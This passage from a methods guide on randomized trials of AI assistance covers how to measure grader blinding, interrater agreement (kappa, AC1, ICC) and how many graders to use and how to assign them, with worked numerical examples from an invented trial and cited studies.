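Petroff and colleagues would remove the "unsure" option and use a simpler index. For a trial of AI assistance, it would be the share of AI-arm deliverables that graders attribute to AI, minus the share of control deliverables that they attribute to AI. With the rates of 79% and 28%, that gives 0.51, which is the number that multiplied the penalty in the bias calculation. If graders take the same amount off every plan they suspect, then

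$$\text{bias} = -\,\text{penalty} \times \text{simple index}$$

Bang's index doesn't have this direct link to bias. If graders attribute 90% of the plans in both arms to AI, the simple index and the bias are both 0, but Bang's index is 0.8 for the AI arm and −0.8 for the control arm. In an acupuncture trial that Petroff and colleagues cite, 75% of the patients who had real acupuncture believed it was real, as did 80% of those who had the sham version. Bang's index was 0.50 in the real arm and −0.60 in the sham arm, though the two groups had similar beliefs.

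Bang's index still helps show which arm's work is recognisable. If people are forced to guess, some will leave the question blank. Researchers who keep the "unsure" option can calculate the simple index by splitting the "unsure" answers equally between the two arms.

### When a guess reflects quality

None of these indices can separate guesses based on style from guesses based on quality.

Leinonen, Zhang and Hellas (2026), in *AI-Generated Slides*, found that students on a university web-programming course were more likely to attribute slides to AI when they rated them lower, though the correlation was weak (−0.28). The lectures mixed ten sets of AI-generated slides with 12 sets by the instructor, who had restyled the AI slides to match. After each set, students rated the slides' quality from 1 to 7 and then guessed, on another seven-point scale, whether AI had made them. The AI and human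 slides both averaged 5.1 for quality, and the students couldn't reliably tell them apart.

The correlation between suspicion and ratings was almost as strong (−0.24) for the instructor's own slides, where there was no AI use to detect. The human set that students most suspected was also the lowest rated, and its code had failed to display properly. An AI set that included a popular webcomic was among the least suspected of all. The broken code suggests that poor quality led to suspicion, but some students may have given low ratings because they already suspected AI, and the correlation can't distinguish these explanations. The same students also rated many sets, so the 459 ratings are less informative than 459 independent ratings would be.

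If AI improves the plans in a trial, graders who think the same way will tend to guess wrong about which plans used it, while graders who expect AI to produce better plans will tend to guess right, even if they see no stylistic signs of AI use.

In the invented trial, graders who ignored style and attributed every plan with an above-average score to AI would be right about 56% of the time, and Bang's index would be 0.12 in both arms. If they attributed the below-average plans to AI instead, the index would be −0.12. AI would have to raise scores by more than three points out of ten for quality alone to produce the index of 0.58 found for Liu's reviewers. So when the arms' scores are close and the index is high, overall quality can't fully explain the index, though graders may still have recognised a specific benefit that adds little to the total score.

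### The case against testing

Few medical trials test their blinding. Sackett (2007), in *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs*, cites two reviews in which only 2% and 8% of blinded trials had done so. When researchers did test it, blinding had worked half the time or less. CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials, once included an item on how researchers had evaluated blinding, but later versions dropped it.

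Sackett opposed such tests because of a stroke-prevention trial that compared aspirin with sulfinpyrazone. *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) recounts what happened. The clinicians expected sulfinpyrazone to work better, so they assumed that the patients who did well were taking it. Aspirin worked better, so their guesses tended to be wrong. The guesses reflected the clinicians' expectations and the patients' outcomes, but were weak evidence of whether the blinding had failed.

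Webster and colleagues reply that the guesses were still informative, because the clinicians' beliefs, even if mistaken, could have distorted the results only if they differed between the arms. This is a good reply, and it matches the bias formula, in which only the difference in suspicion matters. But it assumes that the clinicians held those beliefs while they were judging the outcome, since a belief formed afterwards could not have affected the judgment. Graders of a written plan form their opinions of its quality and its author during the same reading, so researchers will often be unable to tell which came first.

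Clinical researchers partly avoid this problem by collecting patients' guesses early. Tanboga recommends doing so before the treatment could have had a noticeable effect. Graders have no such period because they can see a plan's quality as soon as they read it.

Webster and colleagues also describe a trial of vitamin C for colds in which the vitamin tasted sour and the placebo tasted sweet. Vitamin C seemed to help, but the benefit disappeared among patients who hadn't worked out what they were taking. Webster and colleagues use this trial to argue that researchers should test whether blinding worked, and taste could plausibly have revealed the treatment. But the comparison sorts patients by their guesses, and Tanboga warns that excluding people who guessed correctly, or adjusting the result for guesses, can undo the protection of randomization.

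To see why, suppose again that graders in the invented trial attribute the above-average plans to AI, and that this belief never affects a score. If the researchers discard every plan whose arm the grader guessed correctly, they keep only the below-average plans from the AI arm and the above-average plans from the control arm. AI would then appear to lower scores by about 3.1 points, when it actually raised them by 0.6.

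Real guesses are less extreme, but sorting cases by them can still change the result substantially. In He's trial, cardiologists changed the AI's measurements by about 1.0 percentage point less than the sonographers'. The difference was 1.7 points when they were unsure of the source and about 0.4 when they guessed, whether rightly or wrongly. Keeping only the "unsure" cases would nearly double the AI's advantage. Perhaps accurate measurements gave the cardiologists fewer clues to their source.

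### What a trial can learn from guesses

Guesses are most useful when they hardly differ between the arms. If graders in the invented trial suspect AI use in half of the plans in each arm, the simple index is zero, with a margin of error of about 0.22. A 0.5-point penalty for suspected plans could then bias the result by at most about 0.11 points, compared with a true gain of 0.6. Researchers don't need to know why the graders suspected those plans, as long as the graders had the same suspicions while scoring and would penalise both arms equally.

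A large difference is harder to interpret, but the graders' reasons help. Researchers in psychedelic medicine, where patients often recognise the drug, classify unblinding by its cause. *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research* calls it "benign" if patients recognised the treatment because it helped them and "malicious" if they recognised it by its side effects. In a graded trial, unblinding would be benign if graders guessed that AI was used because the plan was better, and malicious if they guessed from a phrase that chatbots often use. Even benign unblinding can lead to bias, though, if a grader admires a plan, concludes that AI must have written it and deducts points for that reason.

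Researchers also need to know what graders think of AI. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* asked its assessors to predict the result, and 14 of the 18 who replied expected the extra training to help. A similar survey of graders would suggest whether labeling work as AI-assisted might raise or lower its scores, but graders may not score in line with their opinions.

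A label experiment would measure the penalty more directly. After the real grading, researchers can give the graders spare plans from outside the trial, each with a randomly chosen note saying that its writer did or did not use AI. The difference between the two average scores estimates the penalty. Multiplying it by the simple index gives a plausible size for the bias, which researchers can use in a sensitivity analysis. The experiment needs many scores, however. If ten graders in the invented trial each scored ten spare plans, half with each note, the margin of error would be about 0.5 points, as large as the penalty. Halving that margin would take four times as many scores, so the experiment makes most sense for teams that use the same graders in several trials.

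## Measuring agreement between graders

The most common check on a trial's grading is to have two or more graders score the same deliverables independently and measure how closely their scores match. The result is usually a single number, such as a kappa of 0.66. Its meaning depends on which measure the researchers chose and how much the deliverables differed, so a high number doesn't by itself prove that the grading was sound, though readers often assume it does.

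### Pass, fail and other categories

*Percent agreement* is the share of deliverables that two graders put in the same category. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance, so figures like GDPval's 71% make graders look more consistent than they are.

*Cohen's kappa*, which dates from 1960, removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two graders passed plans independently, each at their own pass rate. If one grader passes a share *a* of the plans and the other a share *b*, then $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

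Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which makes sense for pass or fail but not for a scale. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, describes the two usual sets of weights, linear and quadratic. On a four-point scale, a one-step disagreement counts as 0.67 of a full match with linear weights and 0.89 with quadratic weights.

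The choice of weights can change the result a great deal. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed how two neurologists sorted the records of 149 Winnipeg patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the patients. The published counts give a kappa of 0.21 without weights, 0.38 with linear weights and 0.52 with quadratic weights. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which weights they used.

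With three or more graders, researchers can average the agreement over every pair. *Fleiss' kappa* does this and estimates chance agreement from all the graders' pooled scores. It needs only the number of graders who chose each category for each plan, so different people can grade different plans. *Krippendorff's alpha* is almost the same calculation with a correction for small samples. It handles any type of scale and some missing scores, but it ignores plans that only one person graded. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed *AC1*, which corrects for chance differently, for cases where almost everything falls into one category.

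| Measure | Type of score | Grading design |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | Two graders, or every pair in a larger group |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, including pass or fail | The same two graders score every plan |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | The same two graders score every plan |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories | Three or more graders, who may differ from plan to plan |
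| Krippendorff's alpha | Any | Any number of graders, with some scores missing |
| AC1 | Categories (a weighted version, AC2, covers scales) | Two or more graders |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical marks | Depends on the form |

### Numerical marks

For marks out of ten, exact matches are rare and researchers normally use an *intraclass correlation* (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the deliverables. One common form, ICC(2,1), is

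$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{plans}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{plans}} + \sigma^2_{\text{graders}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

where the three variances are those of the plans' true quality, the graders' severity and the remaining error. In the invented trial, the ICC within each arm is 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.25 + 1.75), or 0.53. Nearly half of the variation in marks comes from the grading.

ICC(2,1) measures *absolute agreement*, so differences in severity between graders lower it. ICC(3,1) measures *consistency*, which leaves out those differences, and is 0.56 in the invented trial. Consistency is enough if every grader scores every plan, because a harsh grader lowers both arms' scores equally. If different graders score different plans, differences in severity add noise to the comparison between arms, and absolute agreement is the right measure. The oldest form, ICC(1), doesn't separate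 severity from other error and suits trials in which each plan goes to a different set of graders.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the one-way, absolute-agreement and consistency forms of the coefficient. If all three are nearly equal, the graders are about equally severe. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, some graders are harsher than others, and researchers should report both figures.

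Other versions of the ICC apply to the average of several graders' marks. They are always higher than the single-grader ICC when the single-grader ICC lies between 0 and 1. The average of three graders' marks in the invented trial would have an ICC of 0.77.

An ICC depends on how much the plans vary in true quality as well as on the graders' errors. If the participants in the invented trial were more alike, so that the variance in true quality was 1.00 instead of 2.25, the same graders making the same errors would have an ICC of 0.33.

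### When almost every plan fails

Kappa depends on the plans in the same way, and with rare outcomes the effect is large. Suppose that two graders judge two invented sets of 100 plans:

| | Balanced set | Set with few passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass the plan | 40 | 2 |
| Both fail it | 50 | 88 |
| Only the first passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
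| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the balanced set, each grader passes 45% of the plans, so chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505 and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.505}{1 - 0.505} \approx 0.80$$

In the other set, each grader passes only 7%. Two graders who each passed 7% at random, independently of each other, would agree 87% of the time (0.07² + 0.93² = 0.870). The actual graders agree three percentage points more often than that, out of a possible 13, so kappa is 0.23.

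Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the *kappa paradox*. It is likely in trials with difficult tasks or strict lists of critical errors. For example, only about 6% of the novices in the Active Site trial completed all three core tasks, although instruments made most of the measurements in that trial. Switching to Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha doesn't help, since they give 0.23 and 0.24 for the same plans.

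Kappa is also imprecise when one category is rare. The 95% interval around 0.23 runs from about −0.09 to 0.56. If the graders had agreed on four passes instead of two, and still disagreed on ten plans, kappa would have been 0.39.

AC1 has the same structure as kappa but a different term for chance:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - 2\pi(1-\pi)}{1 - 2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the average of the two pass rates. With 7% passing, the chance term is only 0.13 and AC1 is 0.89.

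Gwet argues that graders agree by luck only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they usually guess on only some of the plans. For example, both graders might be sure about 80 of the plans in the second set, while on each of the other 20, one grader is sure and the other tosses a coin. They would then disagree on about ten of those 20 and agree by luck on the other ten. Without the lucky agreements, they agree on 80 plans out of 90, which is 0.89, the same as AC1.

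An earlier paper, Gwet's *Inter-Rater Reliability* (2002), uses graders of fixed skill to argue that kappa depends on how many plans are good. Two graders who each judge 90% of the good plans and 90% of the bad ones correctly will agree on 82% of the plans, whatever the mix. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the plans deserve to pass, 0.39 if a tenth do and 0.07 if one in a hundred does. AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.74 and then 0.78 in the same three cases. It seems unfair to call the graders poor when their kappa is low only because few plans are good.

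Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that the chance term in AC1 is the rate at which two independent graders with the same pass rate would *disagree*. AC1 therefore rises as the categories become more lopsided, even though agreement by luck becomes more likely. Two graders who each passed 7% of plans at random would have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.85, only slightly below the 0.89 in the table. In Vach and Gerke's own example, two graders each rate 90% of cases positive and disagree as often as those rates allow, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

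AC1 has another weakness on the balanced set. Its formula assumes that at least one grader guessed on a share $4\pi(1-\pi)$ of the plans, which is 99% when 45% of plans pass. Graders who guessed that often would have agreed on about half of the plans, but these two agreed on 90%. Gwet says that AC1 is very accurate when the outcome is very common or very rare, but does not claim this for outcomes in between.

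In a trial, a low kappa on a rare outcome usually indicates a real problem with the grades. When one plan in a hundred deserves to pass and graders are 90% accurate, about 11 of every 12 plans that a grader passes should have failed. Comparing pass rates between the arms would then mostly compare mistakes, and a kappa of 0.07 reflects that much better than an AC1 of 0.78. AC1 is more defensible when researchers want to know how consistently graders apply a rule and have some reason to think that the graders guess only on a few hard cases.

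The raw counts are more useful than either coefficient. In the set with few passes, they show that failing grades were reliable but passing grades were not. When one grader passed a plan, the other agreed 29% of the time (two in seven), compared with 95% when one grader failed a plan.

### Where "substantial agreement" comes from

Papers often translate kappa into words, using a scale that Landis and Koch introduced for the two neurologists:

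| Label | Lowest kappa that earns it |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81 |
| Substantial | 0.61 |
| Moderate | 0.41 |
| Fair | 0.21 |
| Slight | 0 |
| Poor | Any negative value |

Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that one example. The neurologists' unweighted kappa of 0.21 only just counts as "fair", and agreement on the same diagnoses would count as "moderate" with quadratic weights.

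Other scales use the same words for different values. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of surgically repaired heel bones, used Cicchetti's scale, on which 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good and 0.75 or above is excellent. On that scale, agreement in the invented trial is fair if the researchers report the ICC for one grader (0.53) and excellent if they report it for the average of three (0.77).

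Some researchers also apply the kappa labels to AC1, which tends to be higher than kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for one set of personality disorder diagnoses, and labels the first moderate and the second substantial.

A label also doesn't show how uncertain the kappa estimate is. Suppose that the graders of the balanced set had both graded only 20 plans, passing eight together, failing ten together and disagreeing on two, one in each direction. Kappa would again be 0.80, but with a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 1. Klein describes a method, also by Gwet, that chooses the highest label that the true kappa has a more than 95% probability of reaching. With 100 plans, this label is "substantial". With 20, the probability of reaching "substantial" is only a little over 90%, so the label is "moderate".

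No universal threshold defines good agreement, even when the coefficient is precise. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that what counts as good agreement depends on the purpose of the assessment. An ICC of 0.53 could be adequate in a trial with thousands of participants, where random error averages out, but unacceptable in an exam that decides whether one person may practise medicine. The ICC of 0.70 in some trial guidelines is also a convention.

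### Agreement in practice

The trial of GPT-4 and diagnostic reasoning from the first section, which ran in late 2023, shows how much preparation can lie behind an ordinary-looking kappa. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, wanted to grade physicians' reasoning as well as their final answers. For each case, the physician filled in a grid, and graders gave points for every part:

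| Part of the grid | Points |
|---|---|
| Three possible diagnoses | Up to 1 for each plausible one |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 0 if wrong or missing, 1 if partly correct, 2 if fully correct |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | The same |
| Final diagnosis | 2 for the best answer, 1 for a plausible or insufficiently specific one |
| Up to three next steps | 0 if wrong, 1 if partly correct, 2 if fully correct |

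A wrong diagnosis earned no point, but graders didn't penalise sound reasoning about it. Three physicians with experience assessing clinical reasoning first graded 65 practice cases from 13 people outside the trial. The team used the results to choose cases and improve the rubric. In the trial, two blinded graders scored each case independently. If their totals differed by more than 10%, they met and tried to reach a consensus.

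The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.66, which it calls substantial, and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.64. *Cronbach's alpha* measures how closely the parts of a score rise and fall together, not how well graders agree. It could be low even if two graders always agreed, for example if the physicians who listed good diagnoses often chose poor next steps.

The 10% tolerance is reasonable for a single case, but it is five times the estimated difference of 2 percentage points between the arms. Random differences below the limit would largely average out over the trial's 244 cases. But a grader who was consistently five points harsher than a colleague on one arm's answers would never trigger a meeting, and the bias would stay in the scores.

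Three studies from 2026 measured agreement on conversations, which are at least as open-ended as a written plan. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied AI replies to people who had vented or asked for advice on Reddit. Two annotators with clinical training rated how far 60 replies soothed the person, offered another way to see the problem ("reframing") or endorsed the person's own account of events. Members of the public rated the same kinds of behaviour with a simplified rubric:

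| Behaviour | Trained annotators: weighted kappa (95% interval) | Public: ICC(2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 (0.58 to 0.90) | 0.29 |
| Reframing | 0.69 (0.39 to 0.85) | 0.27 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 (0.04 to 0.64) | 0.08 |

The interval for endorsing ranges from slight to substantial agreement. Agreement on everyday replies may also be lower than 0.40, because the team deliberately included many replies with high or low endorsement, and kappa tends to be higher when items differ clearly.

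Kappa can stay well below 1 even after graders practice. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) had two education specialists grade how people handled conflict and managed a project while working with AI teammates. After several rounds of calibration, their kappas were still between 0.45 and 0.64. Some of these kappas measure agreement on whether a conversation held enough evidence for a score, and others measure agreement on the score itself, from 1 to 4. The kappas for the score itself cover only conversations that both specialists scored, so they leave out every case in which only one of them saw evidence of a skill.

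In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured agreement with AC1. Two people reviewed an AI grader's scores for 282 tutoring chats and marked whether they accepted each one. They accepted 78.9% on average, and their AC1 was 0.58, which the paper calls moderate. If both accepted scores equally often, they would have agreed on about 72% of the chats, compared with 67% expected by chance, and their kappa would be about 0.16. Most of the disagreements concerned students who followed the tutor's lead but added a remark or question of their own, which the rubric scored only slightly lower than simply following it. Defining the boundary between those two scores more clearly might have helped more than choosing a different coefficient.

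### Graders who are wrong together

Measures of agreement can't detect a bias that graders share. If two graders fail every plan that has the cheerful ending typical of a chatbot and pass all the rest, kappa and AC1 are both 1, even though the grades reflect only style.

A shared bias can make graders look more reliable. Across both arms of the invented trial, ICC(2,1) is 0.54. If all the graders took three points off every plan in the AI arm, it would rise to 0.65, because the penalty would add a large difference between plans, and all the graders would agree on that difference. Training can have the same effect, for example if graders discuss practice plans until they all adopt the most confident person's dislike of bullet points.

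The members of the public in Chi's study shared a blind spot. Each reply had about three raters, and their majority vote missed 12 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both trained annotators had marked. Graders may also agree just because they are similar. Two AI graders in the study agreed much more about endorsement (0.75) than the two trained people did (0.40), and Chi and colleagues warn that AI graders may share blind spots with the AI systems whose text they judge.

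### Why each arm needs its own figure

Pooling the arms can produce agreement beyond chance that exists in neither arm. For example, two graders might be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one but recognise and like AI style. If each passes 80% of the AI arm's plans and 20% of the control arm's, choosing at random within each arm, they agree on 68% of the plans. Their kappa is 0.36, or "fair", over the whole trial but zero within each arm.

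Agreement can also differ between the arms because AI changes the range of quality. In *Harnessing ChatGPT and GPT-4 for evaluating the rheumatology questions*, six evaluators scored the clinical reasoning of two older AI models from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was higher for ChatGPT's answers (0.62) than for GPT-4's (0.23), but AC2, the weighted version of AC1, was lower for ChatGPT's (0.76) than for GPT-4's (0.92). Nearly all of GPT-4's answers scored close to 5, so there was little real variation for the evaluators to agree about. If AI lifts most plans in a trial to a similar standard, alpha or the ICC may fall in that arm even though the graders are as careful as before. Publishing the spread of scores next to the coefficient lets readers see when this has happened.

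Graders may differ in severity for only one group, as Landis and Koch found when they analysed Winnipeg and New Orleans patients separately. The Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in 84 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, while the New Orleans neurologist did so in 44. For the 69 New Orleans patients, the counts were 11 and 8. If the two groups were the arms of an AI trial, this pattern would suggest that at least one grader was treating AI-assisted work differently.

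The simplest way to check for this is to publish each grader's average score in each arm, along with the agreement. Small trials will detect only large problems. With 40 plans per arm and a kappa near 0.80 in both, the difference between the two kappas has a margin of error of about 0.27. If two graders in the invented trial both scored all 80 plans, the estimate of how much the gap between their average scores differed between arms would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points, which is more than the true gain.

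## How many graders are needed and how to assign them

Researchers have to decide before the trial how many graders to hire and which plans to give each of them, but they can measure agreement only after graders have scored something. *Generalizability theory* helps with both decisions. Researchers use it to estimate how much of the variation in a small set of scores comes from each source, and then predict how reliable other grading designs would be. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced the theory in 1963 and set it out in full in a 1972 book.

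### Predicting the reliability of other designs

The estimates come from a *generalizability study*, or G study. Several graders all mark the same practice plans, and the researchers split the variation in scores into differences between plans, differences in severity between graders, and remaining error. In the invented trial, these variances are 2.25, 0.25 and 1.75.

Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, links G studies to a "universe of admissible observations", which here means all the graders the researchers would accept. If they would accept any experienced project manager, they should choose the G study's graders from that group, because estimates based on three of their own colleagues may not apply to other graders.

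The predictions are called a *decision study*, or D study. If *n* graders all mark every plan and the researchers average their scores, then

$$\text{relative reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{plans}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{plans}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}/n}$$

$$\text{absolute reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{plans}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{plans}} + (\sigma^2_{\text{graders}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}})/n}$$

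With one grader, relative and absolute reliability are the consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the ICC. Only absolute reliability counts differences in severity between graders as error, so it is the right choice when the score itself matters, for example when there is a pass mark.

| Graders marking every plan in the invented trial | Relative reliability | Absolute reliability | Standard error of the difference between arms |
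|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Perfect grading | 1 | 1 | 0.34 |

Adding graders raises reliability quickly but lowers the standard error slowly, because most of that error comes from real differences between people. Adding a second grader for every plan takes 80 more gradings and improves precision about as much as adding 22 participants. Using four graders per plan instead of one takes 240 more gradings and improves precision about as much as adding 39 participants.

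*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests setting a minimum reliability, such as an ICC above 0.70. With two graders, the invented trial would meet that threshold on relative reliability and just miss it on absolute reliability, although the standard error is 0.40 either way. A reliability threshold is therefore a poor guide to whether a trial can detect its effect.

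Average scores can be reliable even when single scores are not. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had 60 crowd workers rate the coherence of news summaries from four AI systems and from human writers. Three people rated each summary, and they agreed little (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22). But when they repeatedly split the ratings into halves with no raters or articles in common, the average scores of the five sources correlated at 0.96 between the halves. The best and worst sources were 1.7 points apart on a seven-point scale, so they were easier to rank than two trial arms that differ by 0.6 points out of ten.

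Generalizability theory can also estimate error from sources other than graders. In an example from NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), people complete three tasks and two raters score them, with a relative reliability of 0.74. The largest source of error is that each person does better on some tasks than on others. By the theory's formulas, using four raters would raise the reliability to about 0.78, and using six tasks instead would raise it to about 0.82. If each participant in a trial writes only one plan, researchers can't tell someone who plans well from someone who happened to suit that task, however many graders they use.

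### Why every grader should mark both arms

Suppose that one grader marks the AI arm's 40 plans and another marks the control arm's. Severity no longer cancels. Each grader's severity has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the gap between the two graders has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.25 + 0.25} \approx 0.71 \text{ points}$$

This is more than the true gain of 0.6. The standard error of the trial's result would be 0.84, and adding participants could not bring it below 0.71. With five graders for each arm, the standard error would be 0.55, still larger than the 0.45 from a single grader who marks everything, provided that graders differ only in severity.

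*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives a general rule for experiments in which a sample of people respond to a sample of things, such as faces or words. Where possible, each person should respond to items from both conditions, so that a general tendency to answer high or low doesn't affect the comparison. Grading has the same structure, so each grader should, where possible, grade both work done with AI and work done without it.

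To give each grader the same number of plans from each arm, the person who holds the list of arms, or a computer program, can shuffle the plans within each arm and deal them out evenly. Shuffling all the plans together might not produce an even split. With 160 plans and four graders, each grader would get 20 plans from each arm, in a mixed order. The researchers shouldn't tell graders that the split is even, because a grader who has identified 20 AI-assisted plans could work out the rest by elimination.

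### When graders prefer different arms

Having every grader mark both arms doesn't cancel their preferences for or against AI-assisted work. One grader may like the tidy structure of AI-assisted plans while another finds it bland. Suppose the number of points each grader adds to the gap between the arms in the invented trial averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.4. These differing preferences average out over many graders, unlike the shared preference of 0.4 points in the first section. Grading more plans doesn't reduce their effect, because each grader applies the same preference to every plan.

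If each grader marks equally many plans from each arm, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2_{\text{plans}}}{N} + \frac{4\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{preference}}}{G}}$$

where *N* is the total number of participants, *M* the total number of gradings and *G* the number of graders. Here are four ways to spend 160 gradings, with the size of each term under the square root:

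| Design | Differences between plans | Remaining error | Preferences | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 participants, the same two graders mark every plan | 0.113 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.49 |
| 160 participants, one grader marks every plan once | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.160 | 0.51 |
| 160 participants, four graders share the plans and mark each once | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.37 |
| 80 participants, two of four graders mark each plan | 0.113 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.44 |

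Remaining error contributes the same amount in each design because it depends only on the number of gradings. Recruiting 160 participants instead of 80 halves the contribution from differences between plans. But if one grader marks all 160 plans, that grader's preference contributes more than the other two sources combined, and the result is slightly less precise than with 80 participants and two graders. Sharing the 160 plans among four graders cuts the contribution from preferences to a quarter of what it is with one grader.

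The number of graders also limits how much a larger trial can improve precision. The standard error can't fall below 0.40 with one grader or 0.28 with two, however many people take part. Judd and colleagues show that when one of the two samples is small, enlarging the other raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a limit, which may be well below 100%.

Ignoring raters' preferences in the analysis also produces false positives. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which all the AI systems were equally good on average but individual raters had favourites. When the same three raters marked everything, standard tests found a false difference in about 40% of the studies instead of the intended 5%. In the invented trial with 160 participants and one grader, the same mistake would produce a false positive about 22% of the time. Readers often can't check for this problem. Only 26 of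 the 95 human evaluations of summaries that Steen and Markert examined fully described how the researchers had divided the work among raters.

Whether graders' preferences count as error depends on what the researchers want to claim. If two particular officials decide which plans a ministry approves, and the ministry only wants to know how AI affects their verdicts, their preferences are part of the outcome. The standard error with those two officials as graders is 0.40. It rises to 0.49 if the claim is about how experts in general would judge the plans.

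### More participants or more gradings

Judd and colleagues and Steen and Markert both find that, for a fixed number of gradings, it is better to grade more items once than fewer items repeatedly. This is good advice when extra items are easy to obtain, as news articles are, but an extra trial participant may require a day's pay or, in the Active Site trial, eight weeks of laboratory time.

When both participants and gradings cost money, the most efficient number of gradings per plan is about

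$$n = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{plans}}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a participant}}{\text{cost of a grading}}}$$

In the invented trial, the formula gives one grading per plan if a participant costs the same as a grading, two if a participant costs four times as much, and three if ten times as much. Double marking is worthwhile when a participant costs more than about 2.6 times as much as a grading. The formula leaves out graders' individual preferences, but researchers can reduce their effect in any of these designs by sharing the work among more graders.

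When researchers can't recruit more people or add more items, they may need more ratings of each item. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated studies in which people rated computer-generated text. With 100 items, typical designs were unlikely to detect a small difference (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1) unless each item had ten or more ratings.

Simulation can also help researchers choose the number of graders. *Roleplay-doh* (2024), a study of AI-simulated patients, generated artificial data with two to six raters and counted how often the expected effect was detected with each number. Researchers running an AI trial can do the same with variances from a G study, and can include complications that the formulas omit, such as graders who drop out.

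### Why some plans still need two graders

If each plan has only one mark, researchers can't tell whether a low mark reflects a poor plan or a grading error. They could still estimate the gain and its standard error, since the spread of the scores already includes the grading error. But they couldn't report reliability, and if the trial found no gain, they wouldn't know whether better grading might have helped detect one. They would also be slower to notice a misunderstanding, such as one grader failing every plan that lacks a budget.

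A reasonable compromise is to have a second grader grade a random fifth of the plans. With 160 plans, that means 32 extra gradings, 16 from each arm. The pairs of graders should rotate so that every grader shares some plans with every other grader. Graders shouldn't know which plans are graded twice, because they might take more care with those.

A sample of 32 is enough to reveal a serious failure but not to measure reliability precisely. An estimated ICC of 0.53 would have a margin of error of about ±0.25. Even if two graders marked all 160 plans, the margin would still be about ±0.11.

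### The same grader twice or two graders once

Researchers can also give a grader the same plan again some weeks later under a new code. These *hidden repeats* measure how consistently a grader scores the same plan, but not how much the grader's settled opinion of it differs from other graders' opinions.

Suppose the remaining error variance in the invented trial is made up of 0.75 from individual graders' inconsistency and 1.00 from lasting disagreement between graders about particular plans. If the same grader marked every plan twice, relative reliability would rise from 0.56 to 0.62. If a second grader did the second marking instead, it would rise to 0.72 with the same number of gradings.

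The same pattern appears with AI graders, which researchers can rerun cheaply. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) simulated 7,200 scores for 120 written requests by learners of English, as if three AI models had each scored every request five times with each of four wordings of the instructions. Repeated scores from the same model and wording agreed closely, with alphas from 0.91 to 0.94. But the relative reliability of a single score was 0.74 when differences between models and wordings counted as error. Averaging five repeats raised it to 0.78, while averaging four scores, from two models with two wordings each, raised it to 0.88.

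Kishore chose the variances, so the figures illustrate the method but aren't evidence about real models. Kishore also built in a preference for longer answers, which the reliability and agreement checks didn't detect. It appeared only when comparing answer length directly with the gap between AI and human scores.

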